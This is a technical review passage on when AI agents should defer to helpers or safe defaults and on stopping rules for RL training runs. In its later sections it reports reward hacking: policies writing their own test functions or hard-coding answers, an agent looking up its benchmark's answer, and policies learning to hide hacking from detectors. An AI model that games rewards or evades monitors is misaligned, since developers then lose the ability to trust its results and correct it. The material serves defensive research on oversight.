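The assumption that dangerous situations are unfamiliar also fails for some tasks. Every successful demonstration of threading a ring over a peg must pass through the same tight spot. The robot has seen that spot many times, so its copies may agree about what to do there, even though a small error can ruin the attempt.

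Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore test for novelty and risk separately. Novelty is the variance between copies of the policy. Risk comes from a critic that estimates the chance of reaching the goal from state s after action a, giving less weight to success that is further away:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a)$$

The robot hands over if either number passes its threshold. In an unfamiliar state, it hands over regardless of the critic's prediction, because a critic that wasn't trained on similar states could easily predict a 95% chance of success and be wrong. The risk test affects the decision only in familiar states, where the critic's prediction has some basis.

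The user sets a budget for handovers instead of choosing the thresholds directly. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of previously visited states exceed it. Because either test can trigger a handover, the total handover rate can approach twice the budget. In the simulated peg task, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

Hoque and colleagues trained a robot on that task and then tested it both alone and with a person available to help.

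| Version | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |
| Risk test only | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| Novelty test only | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| Person decides when to step in | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |

The results support using both tests, but the novelty-only version got far fewer human actions to learn from (last column), so some of its shortfall may come from having less data. The comparison with the risk-only version is fairer because the amounts of human help were closer.

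The researchers also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. When the robots called for help based on both tests, they completed 9.2 tasks on average. They completed 5.1 when people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, even though those people had no card game to play. Well-timed requests for help can therefore reduce how closely people have to watch the robots, as well as how much work they do.

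### Learning when an expert would step in

If an agent asks for help only when disagreement between copies of its policy passes a threshold, it can miss moments when it needs help and keep asking about things it has already mastered. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show both mistakes in a driving simulator in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. When the car in front turned suddenly, the disagreement stayed below the threshold although the expert thought help was necessary. Later in training, the disagreement triggered a request on a bend the agent could already handle.

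The AIM method replaces disagreement with a learned value for each state and action. Training pushes this value towards −1 for the expert's actions, and towards +1 for the agent's own actions when they differ substantially from the expert's. Training also spreads high values back to the steps that lead up to a mistake, so the agent can ask for help before making it. The agent asks whenever the value passes a threshold.

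Limited to about 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM produced a driver that succeeded in 82% of tests, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. Without the part that spreads values backwards, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, so asking for help early seems to account for much of its advantage.

AIM seems to have won by asking for help at more useful moments rather than by asking less. Over the whole run, the expert controlled 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's threshold is also a moving percentile, set so that about 5% of visited states exceed it, so falling values don't automatically lead to fewer requests. On a maze task, however, AIM did ask less, reaching 63% success with about 400 steps of expert help while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

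The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, which never get tired or distracted. AIM also treats any large difference from the expert as a reason to ask, which Hoque and colleagues had already objected to. A robot arm moving through empty space can take a very different path from the expert's without causing harm. Predicting that an expert would act differently is useful, but it doesn't show that the expert's action would lead to a better result.

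The handover can also cause trouble, because people take a moment to react and switching control abruptly can destabilise a moving robot (Kobayashi, 2026). *CubeDAgger* instead combines the expert's action with those of the policy's copies, so that control shifts gradually. This suits steering or balancing, where an action halfway between two others usually makes sense, but it wouldn't suit a choice between sending an email and deleting it.

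### Falling back to a safe default

Sometimes no helper is free, and the alternative to acting is a safe default such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use several overseers to decide when the agent should fall back on one. Each overseer scores every action the agent is considering, and the agent picks the action a with the highest

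$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|$$

where U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, a₀ is the default, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the agent scores an action 8 and the default 5. Five overseers each give the default a 6, and they give the action 6, 6, 5, 3 and 4, which puts it a total of 6 points below the default. The agent multiplies this total by λ and subtracts the result from the action's score. With λ at 0.4, the score falls to 5.6 and the agent goes ahead. With λ at 0.6, it falls to 4.4 and the agent takes the default.

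The penalty depends on the gap between each overseer's scores for the action and for the default, so the agent may defer even when the overseers agree with one another. If five overseers all gave the default a 6, the penalty would be 15 whether they all gave the action a 3 or a 9, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. An action that every overseer considers a big improvement can therefore lose to the default.

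After each step the agent takes, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm done, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. If α is 10% and η is 0.1, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore returns to its starting value after one violation and nine harmless steps, which is a 10% violation rate.

Overman and Bayati tested this in a text adventure game, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as overseers. Each overseer looked for a different kind of problem, such as dishonesty or unfairness.

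| Setting | Ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, and the agent lost no reward under the loosest target. But the zero in the first row is true by definition, because the default was whichever available action had the fewest violations, and the experiment counted only violations beyond that minimum.

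Their guarantee that the long-run rate won't exceed the target also depends on two demanding assumptions, that someone measures the harm after each step and that every action except the default gets a penalty above zero. If all the overseers score a harmful action exactly as they score the default, no value of λ will block it, so a shared error is as much of a problem here as in an ensemble of reward models. The method controls an average rate, which makes it a poor safeguard against a rare disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and recommend separate monitoring for such cases.

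### Comparing the agent with the helper

None of the triggers so far includes an estimate of how well the helper would do. Whether that matters depends on the agent's alternatives. Lin and colleagues trace the usual threshold rule to work by Chow in 1970 on a classifier that can answer or abstain. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss of λ, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above λ. Its own uncertainty is enough to decide, because abstaining has the same result every time.

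A helper is more accurate on some questions than on others, so later research on learning to defer includes the helper's performance in the rule. The agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the helper's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 5% of the loss from a mistake. The agent should keep a question it has a 40% chance of getting wrong if the helper has a 38% chance of getting it wrong. It should hand over a question it has a 15% chance of getting wrong if the helper has a 2% chance, even though it is much more sure of its answer to that question.

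Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, apply the same reasoning to agents partway through a task. They define the advantage of intervening at a point h as

$$\tau(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{help}, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

where U is the value of the final result, minus any costs. Take a task that is worth 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. If the agent would fail with probability p, the helper would succeed with probability s, and asking costs c, then

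$$\tau = (2s - 1 - c) - (1 - 2p) = 2(s + p - 1) - c$$

The agent should hand over a decision when its own chance of failing, p, is greater than (1 − s) + c/2, where s is the helper's chance of success and c is the penalty for asking. If the helper succeeds 90% of the time in every situation and the penalty is 0.05, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of failing is above 12.5%. A single threshold on risk is then the right rule, and the only difficulty is estimating the risk. No single threshold works if the helper's chance of success is 90% in some situations and 40% in others, because the right threshold is 12.5% in the first kind and 62.5% in the second.

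### Equal risk, different value

In this invented example, an agent has an 82% chance of failing a household task if it continues from either of two states. In the first, it has been searching the wrong cupboards but has 15 steps left, so a better model could probably finish the task. In the second, it has two steps left, so almost any model would fail. The table uses the same scoring as above, with quitting worth zero.

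| State | If the agent continues | Helper's chance of success | If the helper takes over | Advantage of intervening | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be rescued | −0.64 | 90% | 0.75 | +1.39 | Hand over |
| Can't be rescued | −0.64 | 10% | −0.85 | −0.21 | Quit |

A monitor that predicts only failure gives the same score to two states where the agent is equally likely to fail, even if a helper could prevent the failure in only one of them. A rule based on that score will either call the helper in both states, which wastes the helper's time in one, or call the helper in neither and let the agent fail where help would have worked.

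The advantage of handing over rather than continuing is enough to justify a handover only when the agent has no other option. If the helper in the second state had a 30% chance of success, handing over would be worth −0.45, which is 0.19 better than continuing, but quitting would be better than both.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by replaying ALFWorld episodes. They returned the game to a chosen point, then tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the game's built-in planner, or quitting. The agents were small language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

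Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed across the range of predicted risk, so moving the threshold couldn't separate them.

Recalibrating the agents' confidence scores didn't change the quality of the resulting decisions either, even though the researchers cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. As with temperature scaling, the order of the scores stayed the same, so a threshold could pick out only the same groups of states as before.

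### Training a monitor on what help achieves

Zhang and colleagues also used the replays to train several simple monitors on the same 26 features of an episode, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. They kept the learning method fixed and changed only what each monitor learned to predict. The table gives the average regret for each monitor.

| What the monitor predicts | Regret |
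|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over will succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and handing over, separately | 0.069 |

Having the monitor predict the value of handing over, instead of failure, removed about four-fifths of the regret. Predicting the difference in value between handing over and continuing did slightly worse, probably because a single difference can't show when quitting is better than both. Predicting the two values separately did best, though that monitor also needed a different rule for turning its predictions into a decision.

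The planner was an unusually reliable helper. When the researchers limited it to two or three steps, only the monitor that predicted both values still outperformed the one that predicted failure. Developers whose helper can offer only brief advice should probably estimate both values.

### A real helper on new tasks

The next test used 300 new ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. After each of the agent's steps, a controller decided whether the agent should continue, hand over the rest of the task or quit. The value column subtracts 0.05 for each handover and 0.01 for each step.

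| Controller | Handed over | Succeeded | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Based on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on results handed over 39 fewer tasks than the one based on predicted failure and completed 23 more. It also completed more tasks than a policy of always handing over. GPT-5.4 failed at 60% of the tasks when it received all of them, so always handing over wasn't safe, even ignoring cost.

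However, the best controller's average value was 0.020, only slightly above the −0.010 that quitting every task after the first step would have scored. The gap is small partly because the scoring makes one failure cancel out one success, but it still means that these agents were barely worth running. The two controllers also received different inputs, so this test, unlike the previous one, doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. It also doesn't separate the benefit of better handovers from that of better decisions to quit.

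Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where "help" meant asking the same model to work out its answer again with a tool. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), though the HotpotQA difference could have been chance. Replacing the second attempt with the correct answer raised the gain on GSM8K from 0.028 to 0.127 but hardly changed the gain on HotpotQA. Weak help therefore seems to be the main limit on GSM8K. On HotpotQA, the predicted risk of failure may already have been nearly enough to decide when to ask for help.

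Collecting the data is the main obstacle to wider use. A developer has to return to the same point and try each option, which is easy in a game but impossible after an agent has emailed a real customer. Simulated tasks could help, and developers don't need to test every option at every point. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, a quarter of the additional trials gave 92% of the improvement when the researchers chose the trials where the monitor was least certain.

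### Asking while help can still work

The value of help can fall while the risk of failure rises. In this invented task, asking again costs 0.05.

| Point in the task | Agent's risk of failure | Helper's chance of success | Advantage of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 90% | +0.55 |
| Halfway | 65% | 70% | +0.65 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | −0.05 |

A trigger set at 70% risk would not fire until the last row, when calling for help is no longer worthwhile. This is a concern for ReDAct, whose calls in ALFWorld were concentrated late in the episode. A developer could check for this by recording how often the helper succeeds after early and late handovers.

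A single action may also be the point after which help comes too late. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which the agent can close, with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent with a 10% chance of error might reasonably open the file without asking, but the same risk could justify a handover before it sends the email, because neither a better model nor a person could unsend it.

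Because estimates of risk and advantage can both be wrong, some developers restrict whole classes of irreversible actions in advance. An agent might read and draft freely but need approval to send, pay or delete, however confident it is. This works even when the agent and its evaluator are both confident but wrong. It also produces some unnecessary requests, and too many would wear out the people answering them.

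## When should a training run be stopped or rolled back?

Developers should stop a run when an evaluator not used in training finds no improvement over several checks, and then return to the best checkpoint. Falling entropy, unusual responses and disagreement between reward models are mainly useful as reasons to run one of those checks early.

### The peak of true quality

An ideal rule would find the point in training where true quality is highest. Gao and colleagues looked for that point in 2022 with a gold reward model. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that in reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

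$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves further away. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. Then log d* is 1.5, so the gold reward peaks at d = 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20, where it is 1.79 points above its starting value. By a KL divergence of 148, the policy has lost the whole gain.

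The formula also gives the cost of stopping in the wrong place, and the proportions are the same for any positive α and β.

| KL divergence when training stops | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the ideal | 85% |
| Half the ideal | 95% |
| The ideal | 100% |
| Twice the ideal | 92% |
| Four times the ideal | 61% |

Stopping somewhat early therefore does less harm than stopping late by the same amount, and small errors in either direction hardly matter. A developer who saves checkpoints can train past the peak, see the quality fall and return to an earlier checkpoint, so stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't make the final model worse.

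### Why the peak is hard to predict

Gao and colleagues could fit α and β because they had the gold reward for the whole run, which a developer training on human preferences doesn't have. α and β changed smoothly and predictably with the size of the reward model. They showed no such clean pattern with the amount of preference data, and Aouad and colleagues point out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for that relationship.

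A limit on KL divergence doesn't carry over between methods. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold reward, and its quality declined at a higher KL divergence. A limit tuned on best-of-N sampling would therefore stop reinforcement learning too soon.

Another option is to measure quality a few times early in the run and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, a straight line in log d that two measurements are enough to fit.

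However, small measurement errors make this extrapolation unreliable. In the example above, the true gain is 1.00 when d is 1 and 1.45 when d is 2. If noise raised the second measurement to 1.50, the fitted β would be 0.36 instead of 0.40, and the predicted peak would be at a KL divergence of 35 instead of 20.

### Responses that no longer resemble the starting model's

Because developers can't calculate the peak, they need signals from the run itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes one from the reward model. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The training objective rewards keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalises keeping any other information about the response.

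They then measure how far a new response's list s lies from those of the starting model's responses, which have average μ and covariance Σ:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 0.1 among the starting responses and another has a standard deviation of 2. A response one unit from the average is ten standard deviations away on the first number but half a standard deviation away on the second. Euclidean distance treats the two as equal, and it separated hacked responses from normal ones poorly.

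If the starting responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. When 128 numbers represent each response, a typical starting response has a D² of about 128, and only 1% exceed about 168. Miao and colleagues flag any response above that cutoff and track the flagged share of the policy's responses, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

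To check whether the outliers were cases of reward hacking, the researchers had GPT-4 flag responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses lay much further from the starting model's responses than the policy's other responses did. When the policy trained on a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reported similar jumps in a simpler index on 16 datasets.

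Stopping training when MOP rose improved the policy trained on the standard reward model, and worked better than adding a KL penalty. But Miao and colleagues tested this with only one language model, Llama2-7B, on general and helpfulness prompts. On the helpfulness prompts, adding the penalty made the standard policy do worse against InfoRM's. The penalty was most useful on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM's policy beat the standard policy by 64% to 8% without the penalty but by only 35% to 28% with it. The paper doesn't report early stopping on those prompts.

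The cutoff of 0.01 also applies to single responses, and Miao and colleagues don't say how high MOP must rise before a run should stop. In theory MOP starts at 1%, but they estimate the normal range after removing extreme starting responses, which tends to push it above 1%. A developer should measure the starting value on fresh responses from the starting model. If 15 of 1,000 responses are outliers before training, a later count of 60 would be a clear change, while 20 could easily be chance.

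The signal also has two limitations. It works only with InfoRM's compressed lists, since outliers inside a standard reward model didn't reliably indicate hacking. GPT-4's definition of hacking also covered repetition, excessive caution and digression, but not confident falsehoods, so an answer on tenancy law that cites an invented court case might not show up as an outlier.

Disagreement between reward models would be easier to add, because many developers already train an ensemble. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both observed disagreement growing during training, but neither used it to decide when to stop. Miao et al. used ensembles only to provide rewards. Disagreement would not reveal a mistake that the whole ensemble shares, and it stays low if training already penalises it. A developer could test it on old runs with little extra compute, by finding which checkpoint they would have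 kept under each threshold and comparing it with one from a fixed step.

### Why falling entropy isn't enough

Policy entropy is easy to record, but it is an unreliable stopping trigger on its own because successful learning also lowers it. *IterSynth* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.29 to about 0.245 in the first 40 steps of training, as its accuracy and search habits changed quickly. Entropy then settled at 0.25 to 0.26, while a separate score for the quality of the agent's intermediate steps rose from 0.32 to 0.38 over the 120-step run. A rule that stopped training at the first sharp fall in entropy would have ended a healthy run.

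Some falls in policy entropy are harmful. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that runs whose entropy collapsed early generally had worse test results. Of two preliminary runs, the one with the stronger entropy bonus kept more entropy and performed better.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a worse case. One policy had gone through its training demonstrations almost six times before reinforcement learning, and its entropy then collapsed under GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 53% to 18%, and its success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5% to 2%. A policy that had gone through the demonstrations once improved on the ten-attempt measure, from 75% at step 50 to a peak of 82% at step 250.

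The single-attempt figures help explain why the first policy didn't recover, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with no right answer. A policy that is right 8.5% of the time produces no right answer in about half its groups of eight, and at 2% this rises to 85% of groups. The share of groups with no right answer is therefore a more direct sign of stalled learning than entropy.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives a practitioner's account of a collapse in the first version of a small search agent. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Learning stalled, but the run didn't crash, and more training would only have narrowed the policy further.

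Verma tried several fixes. An entropy bonus, depending on its size, either failed to prevent the collapse or made the agent incoherent. Loosening the clipping limit for unlikely tokens only delayed the collapse. The successful fix limited updates on the tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy. Entropy in that run still drifted down, from about 0.73 to 0.64, but accuracy on two sets of trivia questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750.

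These runs give no usable entropy threshold. The *IterSynth* agent was healthy at an entropy of 0.25, far below the 0.64 of Verma's successful run. In some of Verma's other runs, low entropy went with better performance, and the book advises reading entropy alongside test results.

Verma also suggests watching how many steps an agent takes per task. In four failed runs, this number became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma's rule of thumb is to save a checkpoint and intervene when the number passes 1.5 times its usual level. Healthy training can also exceed that threshold. In another search agent, described next, the average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7, just over 1.5 times, while test results improved. Its developers had raised the limit on tool calls during training, which caused part of the increase.

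### Rolling back when learning stalls

That agent comes from Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 tool calls per question. Their rule looks for a fall in entropy that brings no improvement in results. H̄ is the average entropy over a window of w updates, and ā is the average score that a larger language model gives the answers after comparing them with the correct ones:

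$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Both conditions have to hold for several checks in a row. The score excludes the bonuses and penalties that also shape the training reward, such as a penalty for repeated searches, so changes in them can't hide a plateau.

In this invented example, δ_H is 0.1 and δ_a is 0.02.

| What is happening | Entropy | Score | Does the rule trigger? |
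|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is learning | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.50 | No |
| Learning has stalled | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.42 | Yes |
| Performance is collapsing | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.25 | No |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The formula requires the score to stay roughly level, so a sharp drop doesn't trigger a rollback. Requiring only that the score hasn't risen by more than δ_a would fix this.

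In the main run, entropy fell sharply and results stopped improving. Tai and colleagues restored the policy and optimizer state from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the policy drifted more slowly from its starting model and reached a higher test score than in the original continuation.

The evidence for the rule is thin because it comes from one rollback in one run. There was no comparison with a restart from step 20 under the old settings, so chance could account for some of the difference. The test conditions may also have differed, since the paper singles out the final measurement, 42.3% at step 25, as using a higher limit of 75 tool calls. With a limit of 50, the resumed policy scored 35.7%. The paper also doesn't give the window, the tolerances or the number of checks, so another developer would have to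 choose them.

There is more reason to act on a plateau when steps are slow. From step 6 onwards, generating the agent's attempts alone took an average of 25 minutes per step. Repeating five steps therefore took about two hours, and continuing a stalled run for 50 more would have taken about 21 hours.

The rule detects stalled learning but not reward hacking. When a policy exploits an evaluator's mistake, the score keeps rising, so the plateau condition isn't met. The paper includes a training attempt whose score could have been misleading. At step 16, the agent found the name of a benchmark, searched for its own question there and visited two websites with the stated goal of retrieving the answer. It isn't clear whether it found the answer that way. Its final answer was correct, so the attempt would count as a success if scored only on the answer.

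### How much the timing varies

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* that developers can't reliably avoid reward hacking by finding the step at which it begins in a trial run and stopping just before it, because that step varies between runs. They did 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function, and in the other by hard-coding the answers to the visible examples. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploited the loophole.

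The study included ten runs of a four-billion-parameter model, with different random seeds, for each of eight training set-ups. Using the median onset in five of the runs to predict the median in the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. If five trial runs had a median onset at step 200, the median of the next five would typically be about 50 steps away, and single runs can differ by more than medians do.

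The error ranged from 9% to 45% in seven of the set-ups and was zero in the eighth, which had a lower learning rate. That zero is probably an artefact, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches the 50% mark. A set-up in which hacking never took over would therefore seem perfectly predictable.

How often a policy hacked before training was also a poor predictor of when it would reach the 50% mark, and some policies that hacked more often took longer. Policies reached it sooner when more solutions were sampled per problem, probably because they were more likely to find the loophole by chance. Starting with easy problems also tended to make them reach it earlier.

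SimHack uses a simulator to predict when hacking will begin. For each problem, it tracks the probability that the policy will solve it properly, exploit the loophole or do neither. It uses a few real runs to estimate how success or hacking on one problem changes those probabilities on all the others. Fitted to ten runs of a much smaller model, it predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%. Those ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took 49.

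A cautious developer needs to know how early hacking might begin, rather than when it typically begins. SimHack predicted this barely better than five real runs did. Its error in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs would reach the 50% mark was 0.079, against 0.083 for the five runs, on a measure that penalises late predictions more heavily. SimHack is more useful for choosing a set-up before training. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to help choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

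Waiting until half of all solutions are hacks is also very late to stop. A training step usually produced 256 solutions, so even a 2% hacking rate would give about five examples per step. In these experiments, a program could find them by running hidden tests. A developer with a detector like that should watch the hacking rate directly instead of relying on a forecast.

Developers could also include such a detector's output in the reward, but Deng and colleagues cite evidence that this can teach a policy to hide its hacking. Using the detector only to stop training puts less pressure on the policy to evade it. Some pressure remains if developers keep restarting until a run passes, because that favours runs whose hacking the detector misses.

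### Checking with an independent evaluator

All these signals are indirect. A more direct method is to periodically run the current policy on a fixed set of prompts and have an evaluator outside the training loop judge the responses. The evaluator could be a set of hidden tests for programming, or people or a different language model for open-ended answers. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with those of its starting version throughout training, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first answer. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate fell markedly late in training.

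The table gives the pattern to expect from each signal in four situations.

| What is happening | Entropy falls while the reward is flat | Outliers | Ensemble disagreement | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is improving | No | Few, unless good answers look new | May rise | Rises |
| The policy is stuck | Yes | Few | Steady | Flat |
| It exploits one reward model's mistake | No, the reward is rising | Often many | Rises | Falls |
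| It exploits a mistake the whole ensemble shares | No, the reward is rising | Often many | May stay low | Falls, if the evaluator doesn't share the mistake |

Only the independent score distinguishes improvement from both kinds of exploitation, and only if the evaluator really is independent. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models is not independent, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. A separate language model may still share people's bias toward long or confident answers, so someone should also read some of the responses.

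Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Testing the agent's accuracy on separate questions every 100 steps would probably have exposed the problem long before the end.

These checks need enough comparisons to detect a real change. With a win rate of 60%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for 36 comparisons and 2 points for 500. Verma ranked several models using 36 questions and got a different order with 500. Even with 500 comparisons, a drop of two or three points between checks could be noise, so it makes sense to wait for several poor results in a row. Using the same prompts each time also reduces the noise.

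Picking the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints exploits the evaluator's errors, though far less than thousands of training steps would. If the ten are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score will overstate the truth by about 3.4 points on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes that bias.

Averages can hide a problem that affects only some prompts. When Miao and colleagues trained with InfoRM, the policy's win rate held up on helpfulness prompts but declined late in training on harmlessness prompts. If one win rate rose from 60% to 66% while the other fell from 60% to 54%, the average would stay at 60%. Developers should score each important kind of prompt separately.

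Independent checks take time and money, so the cheaper signals can help decide when extra checks are needed. A developer might schedule a check every 100 steps and add one whenever outliers jump, disagreement climbs or entropy falls without any improvement. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary evaluation instead of the loss of a whole run.

If quality has fallen, the developer may need to resume from a checkpoint earlier than the one with the highest average score. Hacking can start as a rare behaviour that training amplifies, so a policy may already exploit a loophole in 5% of its responses when its average quality peaks. Once the developer knows what the exploit looks like, they can search the responses from earlier checkpoints for it and resume from one saved before it spread.

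Resuming from that checkpoint with the same reward model and settings would probably lead to the same problem, though perhaps at a different step. If learning had stalled, a stronger entropy bonus or a lower learning rate may be enough, as it seems to have been for Tai and colleagues. If the policy was exploiting the reward model, the developer needs to correct the reward model first, and the bad responses from the discarded steps are good examples to label.
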